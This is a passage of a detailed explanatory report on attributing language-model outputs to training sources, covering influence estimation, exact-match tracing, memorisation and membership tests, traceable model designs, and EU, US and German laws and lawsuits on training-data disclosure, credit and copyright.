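Newer methods can accurately predict the results of retraining under controlled conditions. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix all the randomness in a training run so that only the data can change the result. They compute the exact influence function by differentiating through every step of the run. When they removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The older methods they tried on Gemma did no better than guessing.

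Quirke and colleagues confirmed the gap on GPT-2, an even smaller model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. SOURCE approximates the training run from a few checkpoints, and TrackStar is a fast method that compares shortened gradients.

These high scores come from fine-tuning, not pretraining. For each output, MAGIC has to work backwards through the whole of training using the run's intermediate states, so outsiders who have only the final parameters can use it only on fine-tuning they do themselves. The 7-billion-parameter removal test also used MAGIC on a fine-tuned add-on. Removing 1 per cent of the data is also an easy test, since Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation's error rises sharply as more examples are removed.

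### Influence and support

Even a perfect influence score might not lead to the text that states a fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model. They used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining data, about 160 billion tokens, for the sources of 5,415 facts.

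"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" counts a passage as support for a fact if the passage states it. The paper measures a passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the right answer rises, a test it calls tail-patching.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
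|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect on the model. TrackStar's choices also had more effect in a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, where the dataset already marked the ones that stated each fact. Training on the marked sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

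Many of the influential passages supported a good guess. When the model completed a prompt about the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. The top passage for the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, and the one for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was the biography of a professor who shares his first name. Some results were noise, such as a podcast page for a question about Cadillac. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much smaller Wikipedia model, where only 19 per cent of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned both halves of the fact and 66 per cent mentioned just one.

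Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Tail-patching measures how much the finished model can still learn from a passage, which may be little if the model already learned the fact from that passage early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect that this hides the sources of very common facts, and the log-odds correction addresses a similar problem. However, *LoRIF* reports that tail-patching ranks most methods much as the linear datamodeling score does, and Berdoz and colleagues checked tail-patching against full retraining. Chang and colleagues also found that the gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so it could be smaller in today's largest models.

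### Who would get the credit

Suppose a chatbot, answering from its parameters alone, says that a harbour bridge opened in 1962. A keyword search of the training data finds a page on a local historian's website that gives the date. An influence ranking might instead put a list of 1960s bridges first, because training on that list made the model likely to guess "1962". A reader who wants to check the date needs the historian's page, but a payment scheme based on influence could send the money to the list's publisher.

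Paying for support would have its own problem, since the historian would earn the same whether or not the page affected the model. The designers of a payment scheme have to choose whether to reward support or influence. If they choose influence, who gets paid could also depend on the attribution method, because the methods that can search a whole pretraining set score low in the retraining tests. An author whose text ranks highly for a harmful answer may have written nothing harmful, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unwarranted blame as well as unfair compensation.

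## Text matching and models built to be traceable

Influence estimates take a lot of computation, and different methods often give different results. Searching the training data for the answer's exact words takes much less, and anyone can check the result by comparing the two texts.

### Searching 4.6 trillion tokens

The Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's tool for searching this data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the largest model it supports, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

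The search is fast because it uses an index, built in advance, that lists every position in the training data in dictionary order of the text that follows it. To look up "cracks in two steel supports", the program starts in the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and keeps halving the remaining range. This takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens. If the full phrase isn't there, the longest match for its beginning is in one of the two entries next to where it would be.

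OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest spans of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A span can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the rarest spans. For each one, it multiplies the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data, and the smallest products win. It keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the answer, so the 200-token answer about the bridge would have ten.
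3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, and picks ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, the keyword search, by how well they match the question and answer as a whole.

Multiplying token frequencies favours spans that are long or contain unusual words. A token that makes up one millionth of the training data lowers the product as much as three tokens that each make up one hundredth.

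In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens. The tool needs 40 terabytes of fast disks but no graphics processors.

GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. A human expert's ratings of an earlier version were similar. About 63 per cent of the top documents scored 2 or 3, so more than a third were off topic or too general even though they contained the traced model's exact words.

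A match shows that the model could have learned the words from its training data, but not that it learned them from the matched document. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction, but the line is well known from a *Hobbit* film. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matched documents as causes of the answer or as citations that support it.

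The search also misses sources that the model reworded. For example, an old report containing "two of the supports, both steel, had cracked" shares no long span with the chatbot's sentence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this problem using code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks, because each changed name breaks the match.

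### How much models memorise

A model has memorised a text if its parameters store the text in some form. Researchers usually test this by giving the model 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls 50 tokens, about 37 words, the field's standard minimum. A model could produce a shorter phrase such as "two cups on the table" just because it is ordinary English.

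Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such coincidences happen. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model always chose the most likely next token. The last column is a slightly cautious estimate:

| Length of continuation | Reproduced exactly, training passages | Reproduced exactly, later passages |
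|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the ten-token matches could therefore be coincidental. The 0.04 per cent comes from a single match, whose text turned out to be in the training data.

The rate of 0.74 per cent applies to one model and one kind of text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises research which found that the rate rises with model size and with the number of times a text appears in the training data.

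Averages hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained 77 per cent of the same novel from the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent from its competitor Grok 3, simply by asking for it. Most of their tests on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less. Courts have begun to rule on whether memorised text counts as a copy.

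A model can also memorise a passage without being likely to write it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue each 50-token passage with the novel's next 50 tokens. They compared the results with those for a newer Dan Brown book that the model could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older novel had higher probabilities than any original passage in the newer one.

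Some of those probabilities were still tiny. The highest threshold for any book in the study was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average of about 38 per cent per token over 50 tokens. That is very accurate prediction for a novel, but it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage with that probability. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reliably reproduce only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

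#### Copying in ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models everyday writing tasks rather than asking them to recite existing text. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters from the answers. Matching strings made up 7 to 15 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Explanations and other factual writing contained three to ten times as much matching text as creative writing.

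Fifty characters is only about eight to ten words, so some of these strings are stock phrases. But memorisation also seems to play a part, since the models reproduced nearly twice as much existing text in news articles about events before their training cutoff as in articles about later events. They reproduced more than people usually did on comparable tasks, except for some film reviewers who had plagiarised.

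Those models date from 2024. *StoryScope* (2026) checked stories by newer models against the human-written stories on which the prompts were based. It found a shared string of 13 words, beyond what chance would explain, in 0.63 per cent of stories by GPT-5.4, 0.57 per cent by DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.43 per cent by Kimi K2.5. The test compared each story with a single text, not the whole web, so it doesn't show that newer models copy less.

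### Membership tests

A publisher who can't search a model's training data may still be able to look for evidence that a text was in it by running a membership test on the model. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text, since training lowers the loss on whatever the model trained on. But a formulaic press release has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. One test, called Zlib, corrects for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, because predictable text compresses well.

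Researchers usually score these tests by their AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen other text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models, and the best, including Zlib, averaged 0.68. Given one article from the training data and one from outside it, they would identify the training article about two times in three. The main findings also held for OLMo 3 and two other families of models.

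Earlier results often looked better because the two groups of texts differed in other ways. Several benchmarks compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a test could succeed by recognising when a text was written. Shi and colleagues matched their texts for date, quality and vocabulary where they could. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42, enough to raise a test from chance level (0.5) to 0.92.

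Stronger tests also involve training many comparison models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) reports such a test on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a test with a good score would not be proof. The publisher has to show that the test's false positive rate is low, but measuring that rate requires retraining the model without the article, which nobody can do for a large model.

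Three proposed alternatives are extracting long passages, watermarking the training data, and planting special strings in it. To plant a string, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. If a model never trained on the page, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss of the 1,000. The author therefore knows the false positive rate, but this method works only for texts prepared before the developer collects them.

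Extraction is much more specific than a low loss, but it still needs a fair comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues acknowledge that the Sherlock Holmes stories have no perfect comparison, because there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle.

### Models that consult a datastore

All these methods examine models that nobody designed to be traced. A developer could instead keep some texts outside the model, in a datastore that the model searches for each prediction. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) lists systems that combine a language model with external text, including REALM, RETRO and Atlas. The nearest-neighbour language model, described in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), is the clearest for attribution.

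For every token in the stored texts, the datastore holds a list of numbers that represents the words before it. When the model has to predict a token, the program represents the current context in the same way, finds the most similar stored contexts, and looks at which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two predictions:

p = λ p_store + (1 − λ) p_model

Suppose the answer so far is "Inspectors found cracks in". The program finds four equally similar contexts, three followed by "two" and one by "three", so the datastore gives "two" a probability of 75 per cent. If the model gives it 25 per cent and λ is 0.5, the final probability of "two" is 50 per cent. Each of the three stored passages contributes 12.5 percentage points. The remaining 12.5 points come from the model's parameters and can't be traced to passages in the datastore.

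If a publisher withdraws an article, the operator can delete the article's entries without retraining the model. The drawback is that the entries take up a lot of space. With 2,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a billion tokens of text would take up 4 terabytes before compression.

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, used this design to avoid training on copyrighted text. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain and openly licensed material, and put legally riskier texts, such as copyrighted books and news, in the datastore. In areas its training data didn't cover, the model alone was much worse at predicting text than Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text. Adding the datastore closed 90 per cent of the gap on average.

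Newer designs are meant to move facts out of the parameters. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports that deleting entries from its model's external memory was enough to pass a standard test of forgetting without harming the model's other abilities. *Search From the Start* (2026) trains a model from the beginning to write search queries for facts it lacks. However, a fact may also remain in the parameters, so deleting its entry may not fully remove it. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) proposes checking each fact by deleting its entry and working out whether any remaining correct answer comes from the parameters or from other entries.

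### Separate parts for separate data

FlexOlmo, also from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps data from different owners in different parts of the model. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that some layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how a newspaper could contribute without handing over its archive. The newspaper would download a public model, add a new expert, and train only that expert and its entry in the router on its own articles. Because every data owner trains alongside the same frozen public model, the experts work together once merged.

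The largest version has a public expert and seven others, trained on data such as news, code and academic papers. It has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It averaged 52.4 points on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

To measure how much performance FlexOlmo loses by keeping the data separate, Shi and colleagues compared a version with four experts against an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together. FlexOlmo scored 47.8. The ordinary model scored 51.5 with the same data and about twice the computation, and 46.3 with the same computation and half the data.

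If the newspaper withdraws, the operator removes its expert, which also removes everything the model learned from the archive during that training. In a test without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. Copies of the newspaper's articles in the public data would still influence the model, though. The attribution is also coarse, because the router shows that the news expert contributed to a token but not which article did.

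Dividing a model by subject can also limit its performance, according to *EMO* (2026), which lets experts specialise without predefined subjects. Keeping the experts separate is also hard in later training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that an expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the shared layers stayed frozen, and 46.4 when some of them could change. The developers then average the changed layers across experts. To withdraw one owner's data from such a model, an operator would at least have to recompute that average without that data's contribution.

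### Predictions built from prototypes

PRISM, which Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduced, builds traceability into the model's last layer. An ordinary language model represents the context as a long list of numbers, z, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. PRISM first breaks z down into a few prototypes, which are learned patterns of the same length as z:

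logits = W r + a₁W p₁ + a₂W p₂ + … + a_k W p_k

Here p₁ to p_k are the prototypes most similar to the context, a₁ to a_k measure how similar they are, and r is what they leave unexplained. The largest model has 16,384 prototypes and uses at most 32 for each token. Because the contributions add together, a developer can see how much each prototype raised or lowered the score of "supports".

During training, extra terms in the loss pull each prototype towards contexts from the training data, so that it represents a neighbourhood of similar passages. One prototype responds to contexts such as "The Riverwalk in San" and makes "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" more likely. A developer who asks why the model wrote "Diego" can look up the training passages near that prototype.

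Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over seven tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better:

| Parameters and data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
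| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

PRISM's accuracy was at most about 2.4 points lower than an ordinary model's, but its perplexity was worse in every comparison. On the Nemotron-CC data, it needed 50 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 10 billion. The computing overhead was small, with the largest model training at 97 per cent of the ordinary speed.

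The prototypes also reduce the computation needed to estimate influence. The program can store a short record of the prototypes that each training passage activated, and compare these records instead of computing gradients again. On the 124-million-parameter model, this was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, and the two rankings overlapped substantially. But agreement with EK-FAC is weak evidence of accuracy, because EK-FAC scored low in some of the retraining tests. Ley and colleagues call further retraining studies an important next step.

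PRISM explains only the last step of a prediction. The layers below determine which prototypes match the context, and those layers are as hard to trace as in any other model. Each prototype also represents a neighbourhood of passages, so a developer can't use it to identify which passage the model learned a fact from.

Guide Labs, which developed PRISM with Harvard researchers, has released a larger model that it also calls traceable. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. According to *Alignment Without Retraining*, also from Guide Labs, the tracing tool searches 11 billion chunks of training text for those closest in meaning to the output. It can therefore find a paraphrase that OLMoTrace would miss, but like OLMoTrace, it measures similarity, not influence.

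## Laws and lawsuits about disclosing and crediting training sources

The engineer whose textbook went into the chatbot's training data could ask the developer to get permission before using the book, disclose that it used it, pay for it, and name the author. Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A developer could list every book it used and pay nobody, or pay a publisher under a confidential contract and name no writers.

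The EU and California have passed disclosure laws written for AI, and courts are deciding disputes about permission and payment under ordinary copyright law. Neither disclosure law requires developers to name authors next to an answer. Legal rules requiring credit are much older than AI. Many countries give authors a right to be named, and free licences often make credit a condition of use. But these rules apply to copies of a work, and a chatbot's answer usually isn't a copy of any particular work.

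### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Open-source models are not exempt. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is the same as for a missing mark.

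The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template that providers must use. In it, they give general information about the model, list their data sources and explain how they processed the data. They must name large public datasets, but can say less about private ones, to protect trade secrets. For material scraped from the web, they must give the names of their crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the period of collection and the top 10 per cent of the domains scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers don't have to list individual works, so a newspaper could look for its website in the list of domains, but the engineer couldn't look for the textbook.

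OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists only types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No" and describes broad partnerships.

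OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. In its California disclosure, the company reports that data collection began around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The earlier date may refer to archives that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

Other large developers are similarly vague. By August 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries. They reported in the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version. New versions come out regularly, so publishers can't check whether their pages were included without knowing the version. Some companies, including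 Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

By late 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64. It also listed 46 models that, on its preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't seem to. These are some of the grades from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
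|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) bases its grades on 242 checks. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether people can find and understand it. The grades are the researchers' judgement and do not bind regulators. The pattern is plausible, though, because Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative built their models around openly available data and Bria licensed its pictures, so they have less to lose from full disclosure than a company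 that scraped most of the web.

Part of the vagueness comes from the template. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises it for accepting broad ranges where the group had proposed precise figures. The top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard compared 11 summaries and found Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in this band alongside an open model with only three billion parameters. The grouping may be correct, since a small model can be trained on that much text, but readers can't tell whether one developer used twice as much text as another or fifty times as much.

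The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. On 24 August, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission contacted developers who had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. A company that published a vague summary and answered the informal questions may therefore not have received a formal request. The AI Office can fine companies that don't reply to its requests, and can eventually fine them for not publishing a summary.

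### The copyright chapter of the EU code

The copyright chapter of a separate, voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models deals mainly with permission. Signatories agree to have a copyright policy, not to get around paywalls when they crawl, and to obey robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. They also have to publish information about their crawlers and notify rightsholders automatically when it changes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories discussed this commitment with the AI Office in July.

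The chapter also covers outputs. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that signatories must take technical measures to keep their models from reproducing protected training material, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. An earlier draft also targeted memorisation inside the model, but Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, notes that the final text dropped this. A developer can therefore comply by filtering outputs, even if the model could still reproduce protected material without the filter.

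These commitments do not give the engineer credit. They could make credit less likely, because a model that avoids quoting the textbook also avoids the kind of output that a reader could trace to it.

### California's disclosure law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with no exemption for small companies or open models. Popular AI lists twelve topics that developers must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when the developer collected them.

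An illustrator who reads a disclosure made under California's law may learn the name of a dataset to search, but the law does not expressly require a list of works. OpenAI's California disclosure groups its data into broad categories, such as public material and data from partners. The law sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

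Elon Musk's xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". California replies that it wants only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

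On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports the same outcome for all three of xAI's constitutional arguments. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

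xAI's argument about secrecy is strongest against a detailed list and weakest against what the law has produced so far. A rival learns almost nothing from the words "public internet data". But if California wins because the duty is so general, creators will have a secure right to very little information. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, make a similar complaint about data-transparency rules in general, which they say often fall short of their aims.

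Lawsuits can reveal more detail because a court can order a company to hand over its records, but this doesn't always work. In one copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge doubted this was all it had used.

### The right to be named

Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors a moral right to claim authorship of their work, even after they have sold the economic rights. The right never expires in France. In Britain, authors must assert it, and it does not cover computer programs or articles written for newspapers. The United States grants it by statute only for a narrow class of visual art, such as paintings and signed prints in editions of 200 or fewer.

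A French or German engineer would have a good argument if the chatbot reproduced two pages of the engineer's textbook without naming its author. The argument would be much harder to make if the chatbot only explained steel fatigue a little better because of the book, since the right protects the author's expression and not the knowledge in it.

Under EU copyright law, someone who relies on the quotation exception has to name the source and the author where possible. But the text and data mining exception, which developers rely on for training, lets rightsholders opt out without requiring anyone to name them.

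#### Licences that ask for credit

Creators who give their work away often ask for credit in return. The Creative Commons Attribution licence lets anyone share a work if they name the creator, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. The MIT licence, one of the most common for open-source software, requires all copies and "substantial portions" of the code to keep the copyright notice.

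Both licences leave a large gap for AI. The Creative Commons conditions apply only where the user would otherwise need permission, so a developer doesn't have to follow them if a copyright exception already allows the training. The conditions can apply again when a model outputs a recognisable part of the work, but nobody has settled whether ten lines of a program count as a substantial portion of it.

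In 2025, Creative Commons proposed "CC signals", which creators can use to ask AI developers for credit and, in some versions, a contribution. The signals work only if developers choose to honour these requests.

### Lawsuits over missing names

In the United States, most claims about credit rely on Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It forbids removing copyright management information, which includes details attached to a work such as its title, the author's name and the terms of use, without permission if the person knows, or has reason to know, that this will help or hide an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a developer that removed these details from 1,000 articles could owe at least $2.5 million. A news site can bring this claim for articles it never registered with the Copyright Office, but it generally has to register a US work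 before suing for infringement.

In *Doe v. GitHub*, filed in 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. They claimed that it reproduced their open-source code without their names and licence terms. In 2024, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim about removing this information because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. He noted that the research they cited on memorisation found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorised code in ordinary use. He let the claim for breach of the licences continue and allowed the programmers to appeal to the Ninth Circuit on whether the law requires identical copies.

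The appeal also matters outside software. If the copy has to be identical, a developer can avoid the claim whenever its model changes a few variable names. Exact text matching also misses copies with these changes.

In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, claimed that OpenAI had stripped authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because the sites had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require to hear a claim. She thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles. She also wrote that the sites were really complaining about the unpaid use of their work, not the missing names. In April 2025 she refused to let them file a revised complaint.

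**The Intercept v. OpenAI.** The Intercept, another news site, brought nearly the same claim in the same New York court, and two weeks after McMahon's decision Judge Jed Rakoff let part of it proceed. He reasoned that removing this information interferes with an author's property much as copyright infringement does, so the injury was concrete even if nobody had seen a copy. The Intercept had also described how the removal could have happened, saying that Dragnet and Newspaper, two programs OpenAI had used to extract the main text from web pages, left out the author, title and copyright notice. Rakoff dismissed the claims against Microsoft and a claim that OpenAI had distributed the stripped articles.

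The two New York judges disagree about whether removing an author's name from a work is a harm in itself. McMahon considers it a harm only if a copy without the name reaches someone. Rakoff's view is more favorable to authors, but he ruled only that the case could proceed, not that OpenAI had broken the law.

A claim about missing names can also fail because the copying was legal. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Meta's training on the books of 13 authors was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. He also rejected their claim over removed copyright information, because Meta could not have been hiding an infringement if its copying was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked to appeal the fair-use decision, pointing to conflicting rulings by other judges. If other courts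 adopt Chhabria's reasoning, US authors would have a claim over removed copyright information only when the copying itself required their permission.

### Rulings about copies and memorisation

Most of the large lawsuits are about copying. They affect credit indirectly, because a court that finds a copy of a work in a model or an output has also identified the work's author.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models stored the lyrics, because ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The court treated both the stored lyrics and the outputs as infringing copies, and held that the text-mining exception did not cover memorisation. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, provide information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages. It dismissed one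 claim, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The ruling was open to appeal.

A London judge reached a different result the same month in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, but it still argued that the image model Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed because the model's parameters did not store the photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal. The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, since the Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London judge had evidence that the model contained no copies.

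Getty did win a small part of its case, over trade marks, because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with imitations of the Getty or iStock watermark. These watermarks falsely credited Getty as the source. The *New York Times* similarly alleges, in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, that their chatbots attributed articles to it that it never published.

The *Times* sued in December 2023, mainly over the use of its articles for training and over outputs that reproduced them. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed but dismissed some claims about removed copyright information. He did not decide whether the training was fair use. Music publishers are in a similar dispute with Anthropic over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in that case complained at one hearing that she couldn't get clear answers about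 which kinds of output were at issue.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the largest payment. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 books, roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It covers past conduct and does not release claims about the models' outputs.

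Every book on the settlement's list counts the same, regardless of how much the model learned from it, because the claim was about how Anthropic got the books. The settlement also gave authors a list they could search for their own titles, which no public summary provides.

### Dividing money by contribution

A payment scheme could instead give more to the sources that contributed more. Many proposals use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings. Each member's share is the average amount that member would add by joining, taken over every possible order of joining.

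Suppose a chatbot earns nothing with neither of two archives, $6 with archive A alone, $2 with archive B alone, and $10 with both:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $6 | $4 |
| B, then A | $8 | $2 |
| Average | $7 | $3 |

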